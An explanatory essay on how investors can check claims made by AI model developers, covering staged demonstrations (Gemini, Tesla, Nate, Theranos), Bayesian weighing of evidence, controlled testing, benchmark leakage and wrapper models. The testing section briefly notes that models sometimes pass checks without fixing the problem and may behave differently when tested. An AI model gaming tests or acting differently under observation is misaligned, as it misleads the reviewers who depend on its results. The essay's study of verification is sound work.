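# What technical due diligence can verify about an AI model developer

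## What technical due diligence is and what counts as checking a claim

Technical due diligence is the examination of a company's technology by or for an investor before a deal closes. It is part of a wider inquiry that also covers the company's market, finances, contracts and people. The consulting firm EY lists it alongside commercial and operational due diligence, and describes its purpose as finding out whether a company's technology can support the company's goals.

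An investor in an AI developer, meaning a company that trains AI models, may be paying mostly for technology, and very little of that technology is visible from outside. Unlike an ordinary software firm, a developer may have no product that anyone can try and no customers who will talk about it. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, still had no product when the chip maker Nvidia took a stake in July 2026. Nvidia invested after getting what it called "rare access" to the laboratory's research (NVIDIA, 2026). With a company like that, the investor's reviewers are almost the only outsiders who see the work, and everyone else has to guess what they saw from the decision to invest.

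### Who does the review, when, and on what terms

The reviewer can be a member of the fund's staff, a hired expert or, if the investor is a technology company, one of its engineers. The vendor's guide *Technical Due Diligence* says the choice between an in-house team and an outside expert depends on the investor's resources.

The best figures on timing come from *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. The average deal took 83 days to close, during which the average firm spent 118 hours on due diligence and called ten references. Those hours, about three working weeks for one person, had to cover the whole inquiry, of which the technology was only a part. The figures are old, since the survey ran between November 2015 and March 2016 according to NBER's summary, *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*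 They also cover venture capital in general, and a fund putting a billion dollars into one laboratory may well take longer. At the small end of the market, *Expert Technical Due Diligence*, from a vendor, offers a review of a company of up to 40 people in two to five days.

Usually, the fund's partners approve a deal in principle, formal due diligence follows, and the fund then offers a term sheet, a short document that sets out its conditions. Gompers and colleagues add that some funds send the term sheet before formal due diligence to secure the deal. *Dear Advisor* (2023), a practitioner's guide for start-ups, also places the AI review around the signing of the term sheet. The technical reviewer may therefore start work when the investor has already named a price and wants the deal to go ahead.

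The reviewer must sign a non-disclosure agreement before entering the data room, the restricted store of documents that a company opens to investors during a deal. The developer chooses which documents to include. Under the agreement, a reviewer who finds a result odd usually cannot send it to an academic who could assess it. How much access the developer grants depends partly on how much it needs this particular investor. The funds in the survey offered 1.7 term sheets for every deal they closed, so founders often had another offer, which can let them refuse an intrusive test.

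Financial audits follow different rules. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, requires them in *AS 2401* to seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Its *Fraud Risk Resources* describes this as a high level of assurance. No comparable rule binds a technical reviewer, who owes the investor whatever their contract requires.

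The law can give a regulator's inspector the power to demand records and punish lies. An investor's main leverage is the ability to withhold money, and most of that leverage is lost when the deal closes.

Others can read and dispute published safety evaluations, in which outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, but these evaluations usually need a released model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed current practice and found that most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, which means no access if the developer has released nothing. An investor's reviewer may see far more but won't publish it.

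### Weights, runs, checkpoints, compute, benchmarks

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which determine what the model does with any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. This makes weights easy to steal, and it makes it easy for a dishonest company to pass off another developer's model as its own. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, a checklist for investors, covers where a company keeps its weights and who can access them.

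A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights. Software feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output (the error, or loss), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this for days or months. A run can start from random numbers or from weights that somebody has already trained. This further training, called fine-tuning, usually costs far less.

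During a training run, engineers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. A developer therefore has many models, some much better behaved than others. Brundage and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that an examiner can be right about the one model examined and wrong about the company. The model can also change after the review. The law firm Katten pointed out in June 2026 that a company may retrain its models or change its datasets between the signing and closing of an acquisition.

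Compute is the amount of calculation that a run uses. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A thousand chips running for 30 days use 720,000 chip-hours. There is no fixed conversion between the two measures because chips differ in speed and are idle part of the time.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The score means less if the training data included the questions, or if the developer trained the model for that kind of question and little else.

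### Six kinds of claim

Developers make very different kinds of claims, often within one sentence of a pitch. In the table, the examples about scaling and later conduct come from Safe Superintelligence's joint announcement with NVIDIA, and the other four are invented.

| What the claim is about | Example | Where evidence could lie |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do now | "It fixes 70% of the bugs our engineers give it." | The model's behaviour on tasks that an outsider picks |
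| Whose model it is | "We trained it from scratch, on data we had the right to use." | Training records, and the weights themselves |
| What resources the developer used | "The run took two million chip-hours." | Bills, chip records, payroll |
| What the research will achieve when scaled up | "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." | Results at small scale, and how they change with size |
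| What the company does inside | "We test each model for dangerous abilities before staff may use it." | Internal records, staff, daily routine |
| What the company will do later | It has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. | Contracts, incentives, past conduct |

Claims about a model's performance, origin and training cost should be kept separate because evidence for one provides little support for the others. Suppose a developer announces that it has trained a leading model from scratch at a tenth of the usual cost. A reviewer who tests the model thoroughly and finds it excellent has checked only the claim that it is a leading model. The model would have done just as well on those tests if the company had fine-tuned someone else's weights or spent ten times the amount it reported.

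Claims about origin and resources concern the past, so they are already true or false, but most of the records needed to check them belong to the developer. A claim about scaling is a prediction that can't be settled yet. Scaling up a method means running it again with much more compute, and usually more data, in the hope that promising results from a small model will improve with size. Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, could sincerely believe the sentence in the table and still be wrong. Even a reviewer with full access to the company could judge only whether his belief is reasonable.

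Promises about later conduct depend on future decisions, perhaps by people who have not yet joined the company. Some breaches would be easier to detect than others. Dina also reports that Safe Superintelligence expects Nvidia's money to let it increase its compute tenfold within twelve months. That statement includes a number and a date, so it is easier to check than "one goal and one product."

A company's internal practices are hard to check for a different reason. They exist today, but visitors see how staff behave while being observed. Buyers still ask about these practices, and the law firm Reed Smith advises them to review internal testing, human oversight and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

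UT Ventures' checklist shows how much ordinary due diligence depends on the company having a product to sell. For a first fifteen-minute call, it suggests asking whether the company can give an unscripted demonstration on inputs the investor supplies, what its gross margin on AI revenue is, and who its three biggest customers are. A laboratory with no sales can answer only the first question.

### Verify, corroborate, trust

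Calls to make AI developers' claims checkable predate the present investment boom. When *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) appeared, technology companies were publishing ethics principles, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies kept to them. The paper asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. One of its examples of what developers say is that the company will act "in a way that aligns with society's interests", and it is hard to imagine evidence that would refute this. The paper described such vagueness as perhaps the most serious obstacle. It proposed outside audits, records of how developers build their systems, and precise measurement of compute, among other things, but conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

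That definition sets a low bar, since almost any precise claim has some evidence that bears on it. An investor also needs to know how strong the evidence is, so it helps to distinguish between verifying, corroborating and trusting a claim. Verifying a claim means obtaining evidence that would be very unlikely to exist, or very hard to produce, if the claim were false. Corroborating it means obtaining evidence that fits the claim but could easily exist if the claim were false. Trusting it means accepting it because of who is making it.

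Having access to a developer's systems or research is not the same as checking its claims. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) treats interacting with a system and verifying claims about it as separate capacities, and lists verifying training data, computing workloads and model properties among the problems still open. An announcement that an investor had access to a company's research therefore does not establish what the investor verified.

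Venture capitalists are used to relying on trust. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 95% of firms named the management team as an important factor in choosing investments and 74% named the product; 47% ranked the team as the most important factor. This is sensible when a company is young and has little else to show. A founder's record is decent evidence of ability, but much weaker evidence that a particular training run happened as described. Katten advises buyers to turn technical claims into measurable terms and back them with warranties or price adjustments. A warranty is useful because it lets the buyer sue if a claim is false, but it adds no evidence that the claim is true.

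The difference between verifying and corroborating is one of degree, and Bayes' rule measures it. In its odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. The prior odds describe the reviewer's belief before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds describe it afterward. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

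Suppose a reviewer thinks a developer's claim about its model is equally likely to be true or false, then watches a demonstration of the model. If the claim were true, the demonstration would go well 95% of the time. If it were false, the demonstration would still go well 80% of the time, because the developer picked the tasks and rehearsed. A successful demonstration therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 54%.

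If the demonstration had gone badly, the ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.20, and belief would have dropped from 50% to 20%. A stage-managed demonstration can thus substantially lower belief in a claim but barely raise it. If a true claim would pass a test 90% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, the ratio for a pass is 45, and a pass raises belief from 50% to about 98%. The two events could look identical to a reviewer, who therefore has to estimate how likely a false claim is to pass before watching.

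The line between corroboration and verification is arbitrary, but a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises even odds to about 95%, is a reasonable place to start using the word "verification". Five successful demonstrations with a ratio of 1.19 each would raise even odds to only about 70% if they were independent, and demonstrations that the same team prepared in the same week are far from independent.

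What counts as "costly" in the definition of verifying depends on the size of the deal. A forgery that takes two engineers a month is a large expense for a company seeking half a million dollars, but a negligible one for a company seeking a billion.

### Mistaken, selective and fabricating developers

A claim can be false in several ways, and the chance that it survives a given check depends heavily on which.

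Some developers are honestly mistaken about their claims. For example, test questions may have leaked into the training data, or a bug in the scoring code may count blank answers as correct. These developers keep accurate records and share them willingly, so a competent outsider who reads the records has a good chance of finding the error.

Some developers show real results, but only their best ones. A system that fails at a task nine times in ten has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, and one success is enough for a video. Studying the video more closely won't reveal how often the system failed, so the reviewer has to ask for the complete list of runs or choose the task themselves.

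A developer can fabricate evidence by editing a log, putting another company's model behind its own interface, or having people do work that it credits to software. The last of these is the first risk on UT Ventures' list. Because the developer wrote the records for the reviewer, reading them more carefully helps only if the forgery is clumsy.

A properly performed audit may miss fraud when people collude or falsify documents, according to an earlier version of the US audit board's (PCAOB's) standard on the care auditors must take. Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit* makes the same point about the revised international standard and adds that an audit is not a forensic investigation. Brundage and colleagues expect the lighter of the audits they proposed for AI companies in 2026 to catch some errors but to be less likely to catch deliberate deception. A due diligence review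 that lasts a few days or weeks and has no power to compel cooperation is unlikely to do better.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this affects a reviewer's beliefs. Suppose the reviewer again starts at even odds that the claim is true, and thinks that if it is false, honest error is by far the most likely reason. The reviewer then goes through the developer's training records and finds nothing wrong.

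| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of clean records | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 50% | 95% | 87% |
| False, honest mistake | 40% | 5% | 4% |
| False, selective showing | 7.5% | 40% | 5% |
| False, fabricated | 2.5% | 90% | 4% |

The check was useful because it raised confidence in the claim from 50% to 87%, almost entirely by making honest error improbable. But it also raised the chance that the developer fabricated the records, from 2.5% to about 4%, because fabricated records pass the check nearly as often as true ones. Checking the same files again would not lower that chance. To lower it, the reviewer needs evidence the developer could not have prepared, such as results on a task written that morning or a record held by someone with no reason to lie for the company.

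## Demonstrations and how easily they mislead

In a demonstration, a developer shows a system while controlling the tasks, the setting or the choice of results. This might be a live session in a meeting room, a recorded video, or an account that lets the investor try the product for a week.

A demonstration shows at most that a particular output appeared once, in a particular setting. A reviewer who watches a model repair a bug in a large program still doesn't know whether the model itself produced the repair, how often the model fails at such repairs, whether its developer had tried this one beforehand, or whether the model would work well on the investor's own code.

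A single output is sometimes enough to verify a claim. If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, a mathematician can check the proof without trusting the developer, and earlier failed attempts don't make it any less correct. But most claims in a pitch are about reliability, breadth or cost, and a single success provides little evidence for those.

Tyler Shultz, who helped expose the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, thinks AI offers a great opportunity to anyone who wants to deceive investors. He says a company can easily fake abilities it doesn't have (Constantin, 2026, *Theranos whistleblower says AI lab NDAs are 'likely illegal'*). He also says it is very hard to tell something new from a "ChatGPT wrapper", a product that passes its users' requests to OpenAI's model and presents the answers as its own.

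A developer can mislead an audience by picking the best of many attempts, preparing for tasks it knows are coming, having people secretly do some of the work, or faking the result outright. Real cases often combine these methods, and a precaution that stops one may not stop another.

### Selecting the best attempts

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt is good enough to show, and *n* the number of attempts the developer makes in private. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of getting at least one good recording is:

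1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This formula with *n* = 20 gives the 88% stated earlier for a system that fails nine times in ten. With 30 attempts, the chance is about 96%.

| Success rate of one attempt | Good recording within 10 attempts | Within 30 | Within 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If a system succeeds on a small fraction *p* of attempts, a developer needs roughly 3/*p* attempts to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. For a system that works one time in a hundred, that is 300 attempts. With software, these can be run in an evening, and at ten cents an attempt they cost $30.

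A demonstration loses most of its value as evidence when the developer selects it from many attempts. Suppose a developer claims a 90% success rate, and the reviewer thinks that if this is false the true rate is 10%. If the reviewer watches the model's first and only attempt and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, which raises the reviewer's belief in the claim from 50% to 90%. If the reviewer instead sees the best of 30 attempts, the recording could be identical, but a success was almost certain if the claim is true and 96% likely if it is false. The ratio is then about 1.04, which raises belief from 50% to only 51%.

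Editing makes demonstrations more misleading. Suppose a video has six clips, each showing a different task that the system completes one time in ten. If the developer records 30 takes of each task, it has a 77% chance of getting at least one success for every clip. The chance of six successes in one continuous take is one in a million. An uncut recording is therefore much better evidence than a montage, if the viewer can be sure it is uncut.

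The formula assumes independent attempts, and a model that cannot do a task at all will fail however often its developer tries. But the developer can instead try 30 different tasks and film whichever one works. The same formula then applies, with *p* as the share of tasks that the model can do. Viewers may assume the filmed task is typical when it is a rare exception. Developers can do this without bad intentions, since nearly everyone puts their best work in an advertisement.

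In December 2023, Google released a promotional video for its Gemini model. According to Assembly Magazine, the researchers edited together successful responses. A viewer would need to know how many unsuccessful ones they left out to judge how much this mattered.

### Preparing for known tasks

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X apparently driving itself through streets to the company's headquarters. According to a caption, the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and "the car is driving itself". Elon Musk, the chief executive, promoted the video with the words "Tesla drives itself".

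Viewers did not learn that the team had made a 3D map of the route in advance, that drivers had taken control during test runs, or that a test car had crashed into a fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show it parking with nobody inside. In 2021, *The New York Times* reported the mapping and a crash, citing anonymous sources. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, confirmed both under oath in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Claims Journal carried the Reuters report on his testimony.

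Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what was possible to build into the system, not what customers could buy in 2016. Musk had reportedly told staff he would present it in similar terms, but as The Drive points out, the caption was in the present tense. The testimony is strong evidence, because a senior engineer still at the company had little reason to make the video look worse than it was. It doesn't establish that a person steered during the footage viewers saw. The car may well have driven that route by itself, which is easier than driving a route nobody has mapped.

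A model developer can make a demonstration misleading by fine-tuning the model on the tasks it will show, storing good answers to them, or writing long hidden instructions that suit only those tasks. Knowing the subject in advance may be enough. If a reviewer mentions on Monday that Thursday's session will be about commercial leases, the developer has three days to train the model on leases. Developers do have fair reasons to ask what is coming, such as setting up the right file formats, and a reviewer can answer with a sample file on an unrelated subject.

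### Hidden human help

Google's Gemini video appeared to show the model watching a person's hands on a table and talking with that person in real time. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* explains that Google's staff had given the model still images and typed prompts, and that a voice had read the prompts aloud for the video.

Some of those prompts supplied part of what the model appeared to work out for itself. In one scene, the model identifies the material of a rubber duck after the person squeezes it and mentions the squeak, but staff had typed in that the duck squeaks when squeezed. In another, the model seems to invent a geography game when shown a world map, but staff had written the rules and supplied examples of a right and a wrong answer. For a trick with a ball under one of three cups, staff told the model where the ball started and showed it images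 of the swaps.

*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), Google's own account, gives another example. The model described a still of a fist as a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when the prompt combined three stills of the hand with the words "Hint: it's a game."

Google published that account on the same day as the video, and admitted in the video's description that it had sped up the responses. The discrepancy became widely known after Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote about it. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video at a conference as "completely real", saying that the prompts and responses were real and Google had only shortened parts. That defence applies to the model's outputs, but viewers also drew wrong conclusions about what the model could perceive and work out unaided.

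In a more serious case, Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that AI completed users' purchases on retail websites. The SEC (2025), the US securities regulator, alleges in a civil complaint that contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, placed virtually all of the orders by hand during the first funding round. Prosecutors brought criminal charges at the same time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* puts the app's automation rate at "effectively zero" and the money raised at more than $40 million.

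According to the complaint, Saniger arranged for an employee of a venture fund to buy something through the app, and the purchase appeared to work. When the employee then asked how often a human had to step in, Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. The fund invested $4 million in April 2020 and another $5.4 million the following year, and had recovered nothing when the SEC filed its complaint.

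The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations so that test purchases would go through, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later. Prosecutors say that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate, calling the data a "trade secret", and that most employees did not know the real figure.

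In June 2022, an article in *The Information* questioned Nate's use of AI. The company could not complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023. Saniger pleaded not guilty, and MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he was free on a $250,000 bond. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of such cases, says the criminal and civil cases were both still at an early stage in June 2026, with a criminal status conference due that November. It calls the matter the first of its kind to head for trial instead of a settlement. The account above therefore rests on allegations, though some cite written records, including a June 2021 message in which an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

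If the allegations are true, the fund's test purchase provided almost no evidence of whether a program or a person filled in the form, because the goods would have arrived either way. Having the fund choose the shop and the item would not have helped.

Timing and volume tests could have helped investors detect manual processing. Saniger told another fund that the average order took ten seconds to process, and the SEC says that manual orders took substantially longer. If a person needs three minutes for each purchase, 2,000 orders placed within ten minutes would occupy about 600 people. A fund could have run a smaller test by placing a few orders from email addresses the company had never seen and comparing the times with those for its own account.

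Speed is even more useful with a language model. Nobody can read an unfamiliar program and type a thousand words of competent analysis in ten seconds, so a fast, long answer to a new question practically rules out a hidden typist. It doesn't rule out another company's model, which could answer just as fast. A reviewer of a model developer is more likely to face Shultz's wrapper than a hidden typist, and exposing it requires asking where the model came from.

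### Outright fakery

In a wholly faked demonstration, what the audience sees has no real connection to the task, whereas an order secretly placed by people instead of software still goes through. Quinn Emanuel's review includes a promotional video by the vehicle maker Nikola in which a prototype truck seemed to drive along a road but, according to the SEC, was rolling downhill. It also describes an implant from the company Stimwave with a component that, the SEC alleged, was a non-functioning piece of plastic.

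Theranos told investors that its machine could run many different tests on a few drops of blood. Investors visiting its headquarters could have a finger pricked beside one of the machines. Daniel Edlin, a former manager who helped set up these visits, testified about them in 2021 at the criminal trial of the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. According to KTVU, he said the machines ran a "demo" function that made them appear to work normally while they were not testing any blood. Staff tested the visitors' samples later in a laboratory.

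The blog Awesome Capital (2021) carried a more detailed account of the testimony. A "demo app" kept error messages off the machine's screen, and a "null protocol" ran the machine without analysing the sample. Before one tour, staff arranged a room of machines to look as if they were in use. The blog is a weak source, but *Theranos' Test Demo Hid Failures From Investors, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2021) also reported testimony that Theranos had programmed the devices at least once to hide failures.

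Jurors also saw a 2013 email, copied to Holmes, in which managers told Edlin to change or remove certain results from demonstrations, CBS News' *Theranos Trial* reported. In another email from the time, laboratory staff were told to "hand-off" finger-prick samples for processing in the laboratory. These emails are better evidence than anyone's memory because the people who wrote them were giving instructions, not preparing for a trial.

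A visitor who compared the Theranos result with one from an ordinary clinic might have found that they matched, because a laboratory had produced both. The comparison would not have exposed the trick or shown whether the machine worked.

A reviewer also cannot rely on the sincerity of the person giving the demonstration. Under cross-examination, Edlin agreed that he had never put forward information he believed to be false. If the allegations about Nate are right, most of its staff could have praised the technology to an investor in good faith.

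None of the companies in Quinn Emanuel's review developed general-purpose AI models. Nate's founder had acquired some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but he was selling a shopping service. Google does train such models, but its video was a public advertisement for a model that people could soon try. Staging is harder to detect with an unreleased model than it was with Gemini, because no users will later try the model and notice that it falls short of the demonstration.

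### Would an expert notice?

The public did not learn of the staging in any of the four main cases from someone who had spotted it while watching. Insiders and journalists exposed Theranos and Tesla, Google published its own explanation, and a news article started Nate's collapse. Some viewers did have a clue. CBS News reported that the media owner Rupert Murdoch, a Theranos investor, asked Holmes by email in 2015 about a finger-prick test he had taken as a demonstration, because he had never received the result.

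Designers of computer interfaces have long used "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a participant uses what seems to be a working program while a hidden person produces its responses. Researchers do this to learn how people would use a system before anyone builds it. The method works only if participants believe the program is producing the responses, and its long use suggests that they usually do. But these participants have no reason to be suspicious, and often have no technical training.

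The magician James Randi tried something similar on scientists around 1980. In Project Alpha, he had two young magicians pose as psychics at a university laboratory that studied paranormal powers. Randi had sent the researchers a list of precautions against trickery, which they did not fully follow at first. Their scientific training had not taught them to watch for sleight of hand, and they took conjuring tricks for possible psychic effects. When they tightened their controls, the effects largely disappeared.

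It is uncertain how far this applies to machine-learning experts. They know better than the people in those studies how fast models usually respond and what sort of mistakes they make, so a hidden typist would probably not fool them for long. But they know much less about deliberate deception, and a well-chosen recording contains nothing they could recognize as wrong. Project Alpha's researchers also hoped to find what they were looking for, and a reviewer whose fund has already offered a price is under some of the same pressure.

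Nobody can estimate from the exposed cases how common staging is. Those cases exclude successful deceptions, and an investor who catches a founder cheating may decline to invest and, bound by a non-disclosure agreement, say nothing. Honest demonstrations don't make the news either, so the total number of demonstrations is also unknown. Exposure often depends on employees speaking out, which may be harder at AI developers than elsewhere. According to Constantin, Shultz told an interviewer that the non-disclosure agreements many AI laboratory workers sign are overbearing and possibly illegal.

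### Precautions and what they remove

A reviewer can greatly improve a demonstration without turning it into a full test. Four precautions take so little effort that a reviewer can ask for them in almost any deal.

| Precaution | Selection | Preparation | Hidden human help | Outright fakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer brings new inputs | Stops the developer choosing the task | Removes most of it | No effect | Stops the playing of stored answers |
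| The reviewer watches repeated runs and counts them all | Removes it for the tasks shown | No effect | Makes it more laborious | Little effect |
| The system runs with its network disconnected | No effect | No effect | Removes help from outside | Blocks another company's online model |
| The developer shows its failures | Reduces it, if the record is complete | Little effect | No effect | No effect |

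New inputs should differ in substance from well-known examples, because a developer that has prepared for a famous puzzle has also prepared for the same puzzle with the names changed. Material from the investor's own files works well if it has never been online and nobody sent it to the developer beforehand. Task secrecy and the number of tasks are questions for a controlled test, but even three unannounced tasks are more informative than a polished hour of tasks the developer chose.

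A reviewer can test how consistently the system performs by running the same request several times. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a request can succeed once and fail the next time. The reviewer should set the number of runs beforehand. Otherwise the developer can blame a failure on a poor connection, ask for another run, and so choose which attempts count. Answers that match word for word may mean that the system is replaying a stored response, though a developer can also turn off the randomness for legitimate reasons.

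Disconnecting the network is the hardest of the four precautions to arrange. A large model may need several servers in a rented data centre, with the laptop in the meeting room only sending requests to them, so disconnecting the laptop would end the demonstration. Instead, an engineer whom the reviewer trusts has to block all the servers' outside connections except the link to the laptop, and check that nobody in the building is feeding in answers. Even then, the developer could be running a copy of another company's openly published weights on its own servers, which would work offline. The precaution is impossible for some products, such as Nate's app, which needed an internet connection to buy anything.

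A developer that has kept its records can show a reviewer its failures with almost no effort. Asking to see them is most useful when the developer has shown its best work without meaning to deceive anyone, because it will usually hand over the rest. A dishonest developer can invent a few believable failures. A developer may also refuse on grounds of confidentiality, as Nate allegedly did when it withheld its automation rate from employees as a "trade secret". Honest companies have trade secrets too, so a refusal is only weak evidence of deceit, but it leaves the reviewer with a recording that could have come from a system that fails nine times in ten.

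## Tests that the reviewer controls

In a controlled test, the reviewer chooses the tasks, keeps them secret beforehand and scores the results. This works best for claims about what a model can do now, because the reviewer can run the model instead of relying on the developer's records. If a developer claims that its model fixes 70% of bugs, the reviewer can give it a hundred bugs and count the fixes. Controlled tests can't settle claims about past training or future scaling.

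Ability is also hard to fake on unfamiliar tasks. If a system solves difficult problems that are new to it, the ability is real, but it could come from another company's model or a person. A good test therefore has to establish what produced the answers as well as how good they were.

### Designing the test

The best tasks are recent, private and close to the work the investor cares about. A fund that owns a stake in a software company could use bugs that the company's engineers fixed last month, along with the checks that confirmed each fix. The reviewer should draw tasks at random from a long list, because people who pick by hand tend to pick interesting ones. Someone should also confirm that each task has a solution.

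The developer's staff can read the tasks once they reach its servers, so the reviewer should send one batch with a time limit and hold other tasks back for another day. If the second batch contains different kinds of problem, a model trained overnight on the first may do noticeably worse on the second.

Before the test starts, the developer has to commit to one version of the system: one checkpoint, one set of hidden instructions, one set of tools and one limit on how long the model may reason. If the reviewer has access to the file of weights, an engineer can check whether it changed by computing its hash before and after the test. A hash is a short code that changes if even one weight is altered. Without access to the file, the reviewer can only repeat some early tasks at the end and look for a change in the results.

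The reviewer also decides in advance what counts as a success. For code, a program can do most of the scoring. A model sometimes passes the checks without fixing the problem, so somebody should read a sample of its solutions. For written work, the reviewer can mix answers from the developer's model with answers from other models and remove the names before graders see them.

The reviewer needs those other models' scores to interpret the developer's. A score of 70% is impressive if the best public model gets 40% on the same tasks, but not if a cheap one gets 75%. The public models need the same tools and time limits as the developer's, since a model that can run its own code before answering has a large advantage over one that can't.

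Finally, the reviewer should record the time and cost of each task. A system can raise its score by making fifty attempts at a problem and submitting the best one, but this also multiplies the cost. The reviewer can time the answers directly, but when the model runs on the developer's servers, the reviewer has to rely on the developer's account of how much computing each answer used. The price is not a reliable measure of this, because a company can sell below cost.

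### How many tasks are enough

Suppose a model succeeds on all 20 randomly drawn tasks. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is *p*^20, which equals 5% when *p* = 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. A model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the result supports a true rate above about 86%, with one-sided 95% confidence.

If a model fails each task with probability *q*, the chance that it completes 300 tasks without failing is (1 − *q*)^300, which is about 5% when *q* is 1%. More generally, a reviewer who sees no failures in *n* tasks can be roughly 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

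| Result | What it supports (95% confidence, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 20 successes in 20 tries | Success rate above 86% |
| 50 successes in 50 tries | Success rate above 94% |
| 49 successes in 50 tries | Success rate above 91% |
| No failures in 300 tries | Failure rate below 1% |

Demanding a perfect score is usually a mistake, because a model that really succeeds 90% of the time gets 20 out of 20 only 12% of the time. A better pass mark separates the claim from a plausible alternative. If the developer claims 90% and the reviewer fears the truth is 70%, a pass mark of 34 out of 40 works well. A 90% model reaches it 90% of the time and a 70% model 2.4% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is about 38, above the rough threshold of 20 for verification.

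Measuring a rate precisely takes more tasks. If a model succeeds on 70 of 100, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 60% to 79%, and halving that range takes about four times as many tasks. Comparing two models takes fewer tasks if both attempt the same ones, because only the tasks where their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose out of 100 tasks, both models solve 60, neither solves 20, the developer's model alone solves 15, and the public model alone solves 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favorable to the developer would occur only about 2% of the time.

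All these figures apply only to the pool that the tasks came from. Suppose the model always fails one kind of task, which makes up 5% of the tasks customers will bring. A random sample of 20 customer tasks will miss that kind 36% of the time. But if the weakness is in old COBOL programs and the reviewer draws only from one company's Python bugs, even 10,000 tasks will miss it. Similarly, 300 runs of the same ten tasks measure how consistent the model is on those ten, and are no substitute for 300 different tasks. The figures also don't show how the model performs when someone deliberately searches for failures, or whether it behaves differently when it is being tested.

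### Leaked questions and privileged access

Public benchmark questions spread across the internet, often with their answers, and end up in training data. A reviewer can test for this by giving the model old benchmark questions alongside new ones of similar difficulty. If the model gets 90% of the old questions and 70% of the new ones, while an established public model gets 85% and 80%, a likely explanation is that the developer's training data included the old questions. Comparing against the public model helps check whether the new questions are simply harder, though its training data may have included the old ones too.

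Keeping questions off the internet isn't enough if the developer has them. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The models then available solved less than 2% of them. The next month OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

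No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it was a different version from the one OpenAI had announced, and Epoch's test used different problems and a different computing budget from OpenAI's. A developer may also benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring its own checkpoints and keeping the one that does best. To address this, Epoch withheld a set of problems from OpenAI. An investor's reviewer should ask who paid for any benchmark in the pitch and who has seen it.

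### The wrong model behind the interface

A developer usually lets outsiders use a model by sending text to the developer's servers and receiving text back. They can't see what produced the reply.

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, as the world's best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). People who downloaded it could not reproduce its announced scores, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that it did worse than the Llama model it was based on. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private interface, where the model did much better. Users then found that the private model's answers sometimes identified it as Anthropic's Claude, and that the word "Claude" seemed to vanish from its output.

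Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data and run the interface, denied passing requests to another company's model. In October he published an account that traced some of the inflated scores to a bug in the scoring code. Whether or not his denial was true, people became suspicious because they could compare the interface with the downloaded weights. If the model had not been released, they could have tested only the interface, which gave good results.

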